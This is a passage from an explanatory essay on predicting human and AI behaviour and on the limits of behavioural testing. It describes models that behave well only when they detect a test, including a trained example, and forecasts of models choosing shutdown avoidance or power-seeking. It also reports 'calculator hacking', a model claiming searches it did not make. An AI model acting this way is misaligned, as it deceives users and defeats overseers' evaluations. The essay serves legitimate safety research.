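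Averages are also much easier to predict than individuals. Independent errors largely cancel out, as they do across repeated recordings of a neuron, so the typical error of an average over 10,000 people is about a hundredth of the error for one person. An insurer can estimate how many customers will crash their cars next year without knowing which ones.

### Choices in the laboratory

Psychology experiments exclude most of the chance events of everyday life. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) used data from such experiments to train Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices. They collected 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments and wrote the experiments out as text. In a typical experiment, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, and the text records each choice and what it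 paid. The team started with Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, kept those weights fixed, and trained additional weights equal in number to 0.15 per cent of the total.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest, as well as on experiments that were not in its training data. The percentages below are calculated from the published errors. They give the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model assigned to the choice a person made.

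| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' model for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | none available |

On the familiar experiments, Centaur did better than the psychologists' models in all but one case. The margin was modest, but part of the remaining error is unavoidable because people are inconsistent.

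The results for new tasks are encouraging, but they depend on how new the task is. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on the same data. On familiar experiments, size hardly mattered, and a model with 0.6 billion weights could match Centaur. On 18 new experiments, the larger models were clearly better. All 14 beat the best ordinary language model in the study on the familiar experiments, but only three beat it on the new ones. Oh and Gobet conclude that such models reliably estimate how predictable people are only in the kinds of experiment they were trained on.

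Centaur's predictions adapt to individuals because it reads all the choices a person has made so far in the session. These earlier choices are much more useful than a description of the person, which seems to add almost nothing. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, gave several language models details such as participants' age, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses. The average effect on predictions was between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations.

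### Prediction without explanation

Some critics doubt that Centaur's predictions depend much on the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of its advantage came from patterns in people's earlier choices. It could beat the psychologists' models even when the text did not include a task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four experiments with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted the real participants' choices better than the psychologists' models did, though not as well as with the original instructions.

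This second test is less damaging than it looks, because the text still contained the participants' real choices. A good forecaster who saw people repeatedly choose something other than J would also ignore the instruction to choose J. Oh and Gobet also have evidence that such models use more than earlier choices. They hid what participants had seen and what had happened after each choice, but left the choices in place. Their models lost about three quarters of what they had learned and did worse than chance.

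A more serious problem appears when Centaur has to act by itself. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate it with a game of 100 choices between two options. At first, one option pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, but after 50 choices the odds swap. If a player notices and switches once, a model that always predicts "the same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But when the same model plays the game itself, it never switches.

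Centaur's results in this game were similar, if less extreme. It predicted the next choice better than Llama did, but when it played by itself it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. The player it had to predict was a simple learning program, not a person, so this result is weaker evidence about people. In another test, players must discover a rule for sorting cards, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur had not trained on this test, and made many more mistakes than people do.

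Binz and colleagues found that Centaur played one of the slot-machine games about as well as people and explored to a similar degree. But Namazova and colleagues found that, in the same game, Centaur didn't reproduce how people's exploration depends on the number of turns they have left. Either way, predicting choices accurately one at a time is weak evidence about a long run of independent behaviour, whether the subject is a person or an AI model.

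Other critics object that even perfect predictions would not explain anything. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) write, "Successful prediction does not imply successful explanation". They found that simple changes to an experiment could make Centaur behave in highly implausible ways. Examples given by critics in *Science* (2025) include remembering far more digits than a person could and reacting at superhuman speed.

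*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) points out that a theory of the mind has to rule things out. No serious theory of memory allows a memory to become easier to recall as time passes, but if people's memories did work that way, Centaur could learn to predict their behaviour just as well. Its accuracy is therefore little evidence of which mental processes real people use. Oh and Gobet accept that these models do not explain how anyone makes a choice, but value them as an estimate of how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all. Psychologists can use that estimate to see how much their own theories are missing.

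Psychologists can also use an opaque model to look for better theories. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, studied choices between two products with up to five ratings, some more reliable than others. In each of 25 rounds, AI agents designed experiments to separate two theories, Centaur answered in place of people, and the agents rewrote the theory that did worse. In one of the final theories, people look at the most reliable rating first and work downwards, and may stop when one product is ahead by a relatively large amount. If they don't stop early, they weigh all the ratings together.

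Jagadish and colleagues then tested this theory on ten experiments with real people. Its predictions of the share of people who would choose each product were typically wrong by about 14 percentage points, compared with 33 and 40 for two standard theories. The best theories from a similar search with human participants were wrong by about 13 points, but they had the advantage of being derived from the same ten experiments. Jagadish and colleagues therefore got a readable theory from a model that nobody can explain. They expect this to work less well when the experiments are unlike Centaur's training data.

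### Beliefs and aims

In daily life, people predict one another without statistics. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called their method the *intentional stance*. It has three steps.

1. Treat the other person, or thing, as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it should believe, given what it has been able to find out, and what it should want, given its needs and purposes.
3. Predict that it will do whatever serves those aims if those beliefs are true.

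For example, if Ana is at a party, knows that the last train leaves at 11 and wants to sleep at home, she will probably leave before 11. We can predict this from what she knows and wants, without a brain scan or 12,942 variables.

Dennett contrasted this method with two others. The physical stance predicts a system's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. Someone taking the design stance assumes that a thing will do what it was designed to do, so they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. Dennett often used chess computers to show why the intentional stance is useful. A player who doesn't know how the program works can still expect it to avoid losing its queen for nothing. Dennett also held that a system really has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in enough detail. Many philosophers disagree, because very different insides could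 produce the same behaviour, but someone who only wants a prediction can ignore the dispute.

The intentional stance helps explain why people can be so predictable from hour to hour when their lives are not. An observer can use it to predict what Ana will do in a situation the observer knows about, but not to predict that her father will die or that her school will move online.

The method also works only if the observer attributes the right beliefs and aims to the system or person. This is usually easy with people, since most want food, sleep, money and the respect of their friends. But an AI model's aims may be what the observer is trying to find out. The method also fails when a system malfunctions. If a fault makes a chess program give away its queen, nobody can predict this from its aim of winning, and a programmer has to look at the design. People make mistakes too, but these are familiar,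 so anyone who has been tired can guess what a tired colleague will forget.

### People as black boxes

Several writers besides Altman have compared opaque AI with opaque people. In an essay for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the genomics researcher Simon Myers suggest treating an AI system as a partner in a conversation. They say users should ask for its reasons, change an assumption and ask again, and challenge it when it contradicts itself. They think this questioning should continue while the system is in use, rather than being left to safety testers before release.

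Chater and Myers accept that a language model's stated reasons may have little to do with the computation that produced its answer, but they argue that people are not so different. Psychologists have found that people often *confabulate*, sincerely giving plausible reasons that they made up afterwards, because they have no access to the real process. Chater and Myers think conversation works because people test one another's reasons instead of just believing them.

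This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people's explanations reveal what happens in their brains. But if people often invent their reasons, much of the trust between them must rest on something else, which an AI model may lack. Chater and Myers themselves mention shared biology and experience. They also admit that a system could pass every consistency test and still deceive its users, and they want research on the internals to continue.

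Daniel Elton's *Self-explaining AI as an Alternative to Interpretable AI* (2020) argues that networks mostly fill in the gaps between their training examples rather than follow a few general rules, so a short list of rules would misdescribe them. Elton proposes that a network instead give an explanation with each decision and a confidence level for both. It should also have a "warning light" for inputs unlike its training data, the kind on which models related to Centaur did worst. The explanation must have a real connection to the decision. Checking that connection may require access to the network's internals, even though the comparison with people was supposed to make such access unnecessary.

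Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works*, reprinted from The Conversation, takes the opposite view. It argues that trust depends on being able to anticipate what someone will do and expecting them to respect ethical norms. According to the essay, AI meets neither condition, because nobody can find the reasons for a decision among trillions of parameters, and because AI does not adjust its behaviour to what others think of it. If a self-driving car has to choose between hitting a child and endangering its passengers, it cannot justify its choice the way a human driver could.

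Stephen Downes replied in September 2023 with a parody, *Why humans can't trust humans*, which repeats the essay almost word for word with "human" in place of "AI". Most of it still makes sense. Brains have trillions of connections, drivers cannot inspect their own brains, and the explanations they give may be rationalisations. The original recommends that a person should approve an AI system's decisions or be able to stop them. Downes points out that governments already do this with human decisions through checks and balances.

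The parody convincingly answers the claim that opacity alone makes trust impossible, but it is less convincing about predictability. The original essay says that people are largely predictable to one another because they share the same human experience. Downes could keep that sentence only by limiting it to "some humans". The original essay is also out of date, because language models now readily give reasons for what they do, though it is harder to tell whether those reasons are true.

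### What trust between people rests on

Shared experience is only one of the things that help people predict and trust one another, and most of the others are missing or different for an AI model.

| Support | Between people | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| A similar mind | People can ask what they would do themselves | Partly: it learned from human writing, but has no human body or upbringing |
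| A long record | Friends and employers may know someone for decades | A huge number of conversations, but often only a few months with each version |
| Reputation | People lose friends and jobs if they behave badly | The company has one to protect; the model may not care |
| Law | Courts can fine or imprison people | Courts can punish the company, but not the model |
| A single body | One person can do only so much at once | A company can run a million copies |

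In a 2026 study, Binz and colleagues compared language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and found that the assistants were almost always worse at predicting human choices. In Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the models before this training kept getting better at the task. The effects are small, and the study didn't test whether this training also makes models harder for people to predict.

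Reputation and law still have some effect, because a company that fears lawsuits or lost customers has a reason to test its models and withdraw bad ones. But these threats affect the model only through what the company does. A dishonest employee may behave well simply because they fear prison. Nobody has shown that a similar fear would restrain a model, or that people should want it to.

Copying an AI model changes the risk of error in a way that has no human equivalent. Suppose each of 1,000 doctors has a 1 per cent chance of overlooking a certain disease, independently of the others. About ten will overlook it, and a patient can ask for a second opinion. Now suppose 1,000 clinics all use the same AI model, which also has a 1 per cent chance of this fault. The expected number of clinics with the fault is still ten, but there is a 99 per cent chance that none has it and a 1 per cent chance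 that they all do. Because the copies' errors are not independent, they don't cancel out, and a second opinion from another copy doesn't help.

Copying a network also lets testers start every trial from exactly the same state, which they can never do with people. If an employer interviews an applicant twice, for example, the applicant will remember the first interview.

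## What logic and statistics allow a behavioural test to show

A single failure proves that a model can fail in that way. Trials without failures only put an upper limit on how often the model fails under the test conditions.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and testers try it on n uses picked at random. Each trial is clean with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run of clean trials would be a remarkable coincidence. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that gives such a coincidence less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

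(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the *rule of three*. After n trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Medicine has used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without a death. After 100 operations with no deaths, the risk of death could still be as high as 3 per cent.

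For a popular AI model, even a very low limit allows many failures:

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at a billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The true number could be far below the limit, or zero. Drug regulators also use the rule for side effects that did not appear in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make such a side effect look more common than it is.

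Anyone who wants a best estimate instead of a limit has to say what they believed before the test. If they considered all failure rates from 0 to 1 equally likely, they should expect about 100,000 failures a day after 10,000 clean trials. If they started from the Jeffreys prior, another standard way to represent ignorance, they should expect about 50,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral starting points can conflict like this, and recommends using all the real information available about the system.

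The rule also assumes the trials are independent. Suppose 10,000 prompts consist of 100 questions, each worded in 100 ways. If the model treats all versions of a question alike, the test amounts to only 100 independent trials, and the limit rises from 0.03 per cent to 3 per cent.

The other assumption is that test conditions match those of real use. An attacker can easily make this assumption false, because a failure that happens once in a billion ordinary conversations may happen every time for someone who has found the right prompt.

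### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers had this problem long before language models. An often-quoted requirement for civil airliners allows fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that a complex program was this reliable.

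They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about the program and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer,

probability of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. So 1,000 hours without failure give an even chance of another 1,000, and an even chance of a billion more requires a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. Someone who tests for only 1,000 hours but wants an even chance of a million more must more or less have believed before the test that the system would last that long.

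Finding and fixing faults also improves reliability more slowly as testing continues. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected wait for the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later repairs remove rarer ones and make less difference. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, a particular concern with neural networks because further training may change weights that the model uses for many other things. Strictly speaking, the count of clean trials starts again from zero after a repair.

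Some complex products are extremely reliable, but people know this from the record of many copies in use. Language models can build up such a record quickly. At a billion uses a day, a model would reach the 3 billion trials in the last row of the table in three days. But this evidence comes only after release, and someone has to notice every failure.

Littlewood and Strigini thought it more promising to arrange a system's surroundings so that its software doesn't need to be so reliable. British guidelines for nuclear power stations did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Such limits lead engineers to add separate safety mechanisms. An AI company can likewise put a filter on a model's responses. If the model produces something dangerous once in 10,000 uses and the filter independently misses one dangerous response in 10,000, only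 one use in 100 million does harm. But in experiments, programs written by separate teams often failed on the same difficult inputs, and a filter adds no protection if it misses exactly the dangerous responses that the model produces.

### A machine that converses from a table

A failure rate, however low, does not reveal how a system produces its answers. The philosopher Ned Block showed this with an imaginary machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the ability to respond sensibly to anything a person might type. Many people took this view from Alan Turing's proposal to test machines by conversation.

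Block imagines a machine that uses a list, compiled by a large team, of every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible.

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

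The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the team member who thought of it. Block compares the machine to someone who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. That person plays brilliant moves but may know nothing about strategy. Block claims that some processes are not intelligent, even if they produce the same behaviour as intelligent ones in every possible situation. He accepts that Martians could be intelligent with mental processes very different from human ones.

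Not everyone accepts this. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that nobody would have to write the table by hand. Programmers often speed up a program by calculating its answers in advance and storing them. Doing this to a computer model of a human mind could in principle produce a table like Block's, and McDermott sees no good reason to say that this would remove the intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply, holds that the machine's use of language shows that it lacks intelligence, so there is no need to look at its inner process.

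The table would also be too large to build. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers this objection by arguing that a claim about what intelligence *is* fails if a counterexample is merely logically possible.

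A model with a trillion weights is too small to hold a table of replies to every possible conversation, so if it can converse sensibly on almost any subject, it must work out most of its replies in a more compact way. This conclusion depends on the model's size as well as its behaviour. Many different programs would still be consistent with both, because a rule such as "behave well if this looks like a test" takes up hardly more space than "behave well".

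### Systems that a test cannot tell apart

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, February 2026) formalises this worry as a theorem. The theorem concerns *evaluation awareness*, which a model has if its behaviour depends on any signal that differs, on average, between tests and real use. The signal could be an instruction that announces a test, or a subtle one such as unusually tidy formatting. The term does not imply consciousness or intent. A model may have learned habits that work only with the formatting of tests, or it may pursue other aims when it detects no test, and the two cases can look the same within the test.

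Santos-Grueiro treats the tester's task as choosing between hypotheses about how a model behaves in every situation. For any test, the *indistinguishability set* contains all the hypotheses that predict the same results on that test as the true one. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Testers observe only a finite part of all possible interactions.
- Some hypotheses allow the model's behaviour to depend on the signal.
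- At least two different hypotheses agree on everything in the test but disagree elsewhere.

It follows that no analysis of the test results can determine which of these hypotheses is true. To prove it, take any possible transcript, in which the tester sends inputs o₁, o₂, … and the model replies a₁, a₂, …. For a given signal z,

P(transcript) = P(o₁) × π(a₁ | o₁, z) × P(o₂ | o₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | o₁, a₁, o₂, z) × …

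where π is the probability that the model gives a certain reply. The probabilities of the inputs depend on the tester's procedure, which is the same whichever hypothesis is true. The probabilities of the replies are the same by assumption. So both hypotheses give every transcript the same probability, and this remains true after averaging over the possible signals. Every score that a tester could calculate from the transcripts is then equally likely under both. Running the same test a million times would not help.

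The proof is short because the third assumption already implies most of the conclusion. Any finite test leaves some behaviour unobserved, with or without evaluation awareness. If the faults are ordinary ones and the testers sample from real use, the rule of three still gives an upper bound on how often the model fails. Evaluation awareness invalidates that bound, because the model may behave differently on inputs that do not look like tests.

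A simulation by Santos-Grueiro shows how large the difference can be. Agents had to cross a grid with lava in it. A robust agent always avoided the lava, while a conditional agent took a risky shortcut unless it saw plenty of guardrails. All the test layouts had guardrails, but only half of the deployment layouts did. Each agent made 100,000 attempts in each setting.

| Agent | Failures in the test | Failures in use |
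|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Conditional | 0.008% | 48% |

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to respond one way when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another way when told that it was in real use.

### What a pass does to the odds

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change beliefs, leads to the same conclusion. Call a model *well-meaning* if it behaves well whether or not anyone is testing it, and *merely compliant* if it behaves well only when it detects a test. After a pass,

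new odds = old odds × P(pass if well-meaning) / P(pass if merely compliant)

If a tester starts with odds of 6 to 1 in favour of a well-meaning model, and both kinds of model pass 99 per cent of the time, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.99/0.99 = 1. The odds therefore stay at 6 to 1, however many times the model passes.

Passing can still be good news, because it counts against models that are openly faulty. Suppose that a tester starts with the beliefs in the second column:

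| Kind of model | Belief before the test | Chance of passing | Belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning | 60% | 100% | 85% |
| Merely compliant | 10% | 100% | 14% |
| Openly faulty | 30% | 1% | 0.4% |

The tester should now be much more confident that the model is well-meaning. They should also think it more likely than before that the model is merely compliant, because the test has ruled out only the third possibility. Further passes can raise their confidence that the model is well-meaning from 85 per cent to about 86 at most.

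The calculation changes if the compliant model sometimes fails to notice a test. Suppose it passes each test only 90 per cent of the time, independently, while a well-meaning model always passes. Fifty passes then multiply the odds that the model is well-meaning by 1/0.9⁵⁰, or about 194, so odds of 6 to 1 become more than 1,000 to 1. Tests that a model cannot easily recognise therefore provide much stronger evidence than repeated tests of a familiar kind.

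This also applies to people. An employee who is honest only while the manager is watching will pass every inspection. Employers have known many people, so they can usually estimate before any test how likely an employee is to be honest. That estimate is much harder to make for an AI model.

### How much the theorem leaves open

Santos-Grueiro does not claim that merely compliant models are common, or that good behaviour is a sign of deception. Deliberately training a model to switch between two responses shows that such models can exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them. Behavioural tests are still useful despite the theorem, because they find real faults and filter out incompetent systems.

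Testers can also shrink the indistinguishability set. Each new kind of situation they include eliminates the hypotheses that predict something else there. Making tests more realistic weakens the signal, and Santos-Grueiro proves that this limits how differently a model can behave:

V ≤ √(2I)

Here V is the largest difference between the probability of any kind of behaviour in tests and its probability in use. I is how much information the model's observations carry about whether it is being tested or used. If they carry none, V is 0.

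Suppose tests and real uses are equally common, and the best possible guess about whether the model is being tested or used, based on everything it observes, would be right 55 per cent of the time. Then no behaviour can be more than 10 percentage points more likely in use than in tests. This is reassuring about common behaviour but not about rare failures. If tests and real use were indistinguishable, 10,000 trials without a failure would limit the failure rate to about 3 in 10,000. To guarantee that the difference between tests and use is no larger than that, testers would have to ensure that the best guess was right no more than 50.015 per cent of the time.

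If testers could draw all their tests at random from real use, no signal would distinguish tests from real use, and the rule of three would apply again. But some important situations may not have occurred yet, such as a model's first real chance to switch off its monitoring. Testers have to stage these situations, and the staged versions may contain clues that they are tests. Researchers can measure how often a model detects these clues.

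Santos-Grueiro recommends that testers record a model's activations along with its replies. This is sensible because a merely compliant model has to detect the signal during the test too, which may leave a trace in the activations. But a well-meaning model may also notice that it is being tested, so such a trace would not prove that anything is wrong. Activations recorded during a finite set of tests are also incomplete, and Santos-Grueiro accepts that current tools may not be good enough to give reliable guarantees.

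### Behaviour certificates

An earlier proposal was more optimistic about testing from outside. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argued that being able to run a model at will is enough to judge whether it deserves trust, even if nobody can see inside it. In Shen's account, trust needs a *contract*, which states the tasks a model should do, the kind of data it will meet and what counts as success. People then collect *behaviour certificates*, each of which pairs a piece of evidence with a conclusion about the model's behaviour. Evidence can come from running the model, from its design or from looking inside it:

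| Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| A model makes few errors on new data of a certain kind | It will make about as few on more data of that kind |
| The design of a network ignores the order of its inputs | Changing the order will never change the output |
| A model recognises a photograph but not a rotated copy | It will probably fail on other rotated photographs |
| A model uses spoons to recognise chocolate sauce | It will probably misclassify pictures of spoons without sauce |

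Shen suggests grading each certificate from 1 to 5 for correctness, relevance to the contract and ease of understanding. A mathematical proof may score 5 for correctness but only 1 or 2 for relevance. A common mistake with early medical models was to test them on patients at one hospital and conclude that they would work at another, when the evidence supported a conclusion only about the first.

Shen's claim and the theorem are compatible because they assume different amounts of testing. Shen treats a model as a function whose output is fixed by its input, which includes any random numbers the model uses. A merely compliant model fits this description, since any signs that it is being tested are part of its input. Someone who could try every input would eventually find the ones on which it misbehaves, but real testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. Being able to run a model at will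 is therefore enough in principle, but in practice testers also need to know which inputs to try.

Shen agrees that looking inside a model can help with this, especially in finding weaknesses. In the spoon example, it was enough to discover that the model relied on spoons, and no pictures of spoons without sauce were needed. Shen also warns that an explanation can be wrong, so people have to decide whether to trust the explanation as well as the model.

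Combining several kinds of evidence helps less with rare failures than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much a developer's good record should count. If all n earlier products met the standard, and the observer began with no opinion about the developer, the probability that the next one will meet it is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If a company's first eight models were safe, the estimated probability that its ninth is safe would be 9/10, which leaves a 10 per cent chance that it is not. That is a better starting point than complete ignorance, but it can't replace billions of clean trials.

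Behavioural tests that a well-meaning model and a merely compliant one would both always pass do not help to tell them apart, but other evidence can, even if it is imperfect. Suppose that a scan of a model's activations flags 80 per cent of merely compliant models and 10 per cent of well-meaning ones. If the odds that a model is well-meaning start at 6 to 1 and the scan does not flag it, they are multiplied by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 and rise to 27 to 1. If the scan does flag it, they are multiplied by 0.1/0.8 and fall to 3 to 4. These figures are invented, and the calculation for a real model would require measuring how often the scan misses a merely compliant model and how often it flags a well-meaning one.

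## Measurements of how well the behaviour of AI models can be predicted

Researchers can also test directly how predictable a model is, by forecasting its behaviour and counting how many forecasts come true. Forecasts have come from people who had seen a few of the model's answers, from formulas fitted to test results, and from other AI models that had read the first model's account of itself.

### Where people expect a model to fail

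Anyone who gives work to a chatbot is predicting how well it will do. Someone who has seen it solve a difficult equation will probably trust it to add up a restaurant bill, because a person who can do the first can nearly always do the second. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of such inferences, covering 79 tasks from two standard sets of test questions. People saw what a model got right or wrong and judged where else it might succeed. Their judgements were consistent enough for a program to predict them.

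The models did not fit these expectations. When mistakes were heavily penalised, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it. Suppose people trust a weak model with only 10 easy questions, and it gets them all right. They trust a strong model with 100 questions, and it gets 95 right. If each right answer adds 1 point and each mistake subtracts 50, the weak model scores 10 and the strong one scores −155.

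Models have improved greatly since GPT-4 came out in 2023, but Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity's First Exam* that the best models of late 2026 still make mistakes that look absurd to people. The team, who work at Google, started with popular social-media posts about elementary errors and wrote new questions of the same kinds. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. People had to be able to solve each question without expert knowledge, a failure had to seem shocking, and at least one of five models available in May and June 2026 had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The team did not ask anyone to forecast how the models would do.

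*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variations in a family. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 per cent on this stricter measure.

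The errors seem to be concentrated in certain families of questions. If a model were right 97 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get eight answers in a row right only 78 per cent of the time (0.97⁸). Two tries at each question in a family already make eight answers, yet the average was 86 per cent. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. A user who knows this can predict a model's mistakes better than from the single-try score alone.

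Kelly and colleagues limited the exam to single questions and answers so that the results would reflect the model rather than the tools around it. The variations provide some evidence that a score carries over to a slightly different question, but not to a different kind of task. The score may not carry over to a new version of the model either, because the team chose questions that models from the spring had failed, and a later model may have different weak points. Long jobs are even harder to predict. If errors are independent and can't be corrected, a model that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time would finish 50 steps without a mistake only 22 per cent of the time.

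### Forecasting failures too rare to see

If testers record only passes and failures, a test without failures gives them just an upper limit on the failure rate, by the rule of three. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same test by measuring how close each prompt came to causing a failure. A chatbot's answers vary, so a prompt that nearly always gets a refusal may occasionally get dangerous instructions. The researchers call a prompt's chance of getting such instructions its *elicitation probability*, and use it to make a forecast in four steps.

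1. Measure the elicitation probability, p, of every prompt in a test set of, say, 1,000. Testers can do this by collecting many answers to each prompt, or by calculating the probability of one particular harmful answer.
2. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line until the share is 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in real use. The score at that point gives a forecast of p for the riskiest of the n prompts.

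The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many measurements. If the line holds, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Here is an invented example:

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest one | How testers know |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
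| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |

Between the first two rows, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. Reducing 4.61 by another third gives 3.07, which makes p equal to e^(−3.07), or 4.6 per cent.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on several Claude models with prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. From at most 1,000 prompts, they forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be, and 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts were far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the straight line. Underestimates matter more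 than overestimates because they give developers a false sense of security.

The team also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself, under thousands of different instructions. They forecast the model's highest probability of choosing the bad option, with an average error of 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where the bad option had never been the more likely choice during the test.

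An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten can still help a developer who has seen no failures and may otherwise have no estimate at all. The method's weakness is that it assumes the model and the source of its prompts stay the same. In the experiments, the test prompts and the prompts in "use" came from the same source, and only their number changed, by a factor of a thousand at most. Attackers who adapt their prompts to the model, or customers who find a new use for it, would break this assumption. Testers would have to measure the probabilities again for each new version of the model. The experiments also covered only single answers, not long runs in which one action leads to another.

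### Replaying old conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI tries to predict a new model's behaviour with real users. The researchers take past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of tools. The share of bad replies is the forecast, and after the release the researchers run the same checks on real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before they looked at the outcomes.

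The replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past, got the direction right in 7.

The simple forecast that nothing would change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the replays predicted the new rates more closely than the previous model's rates did in 11 of the 20 categories, but they were no better overall. Large changes occurred in 11 categories, and the replays were closer in 8 of those. Replaying conversations is therefore most useful when a new model differs a lot from the old one, which developers may not know beforehand.

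The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of their large errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find unfamiliar faults. It first appeared with GPT-5.1. The team later ran an automated search on replayed conversations and concluded that this search would have revealed the problem before release.

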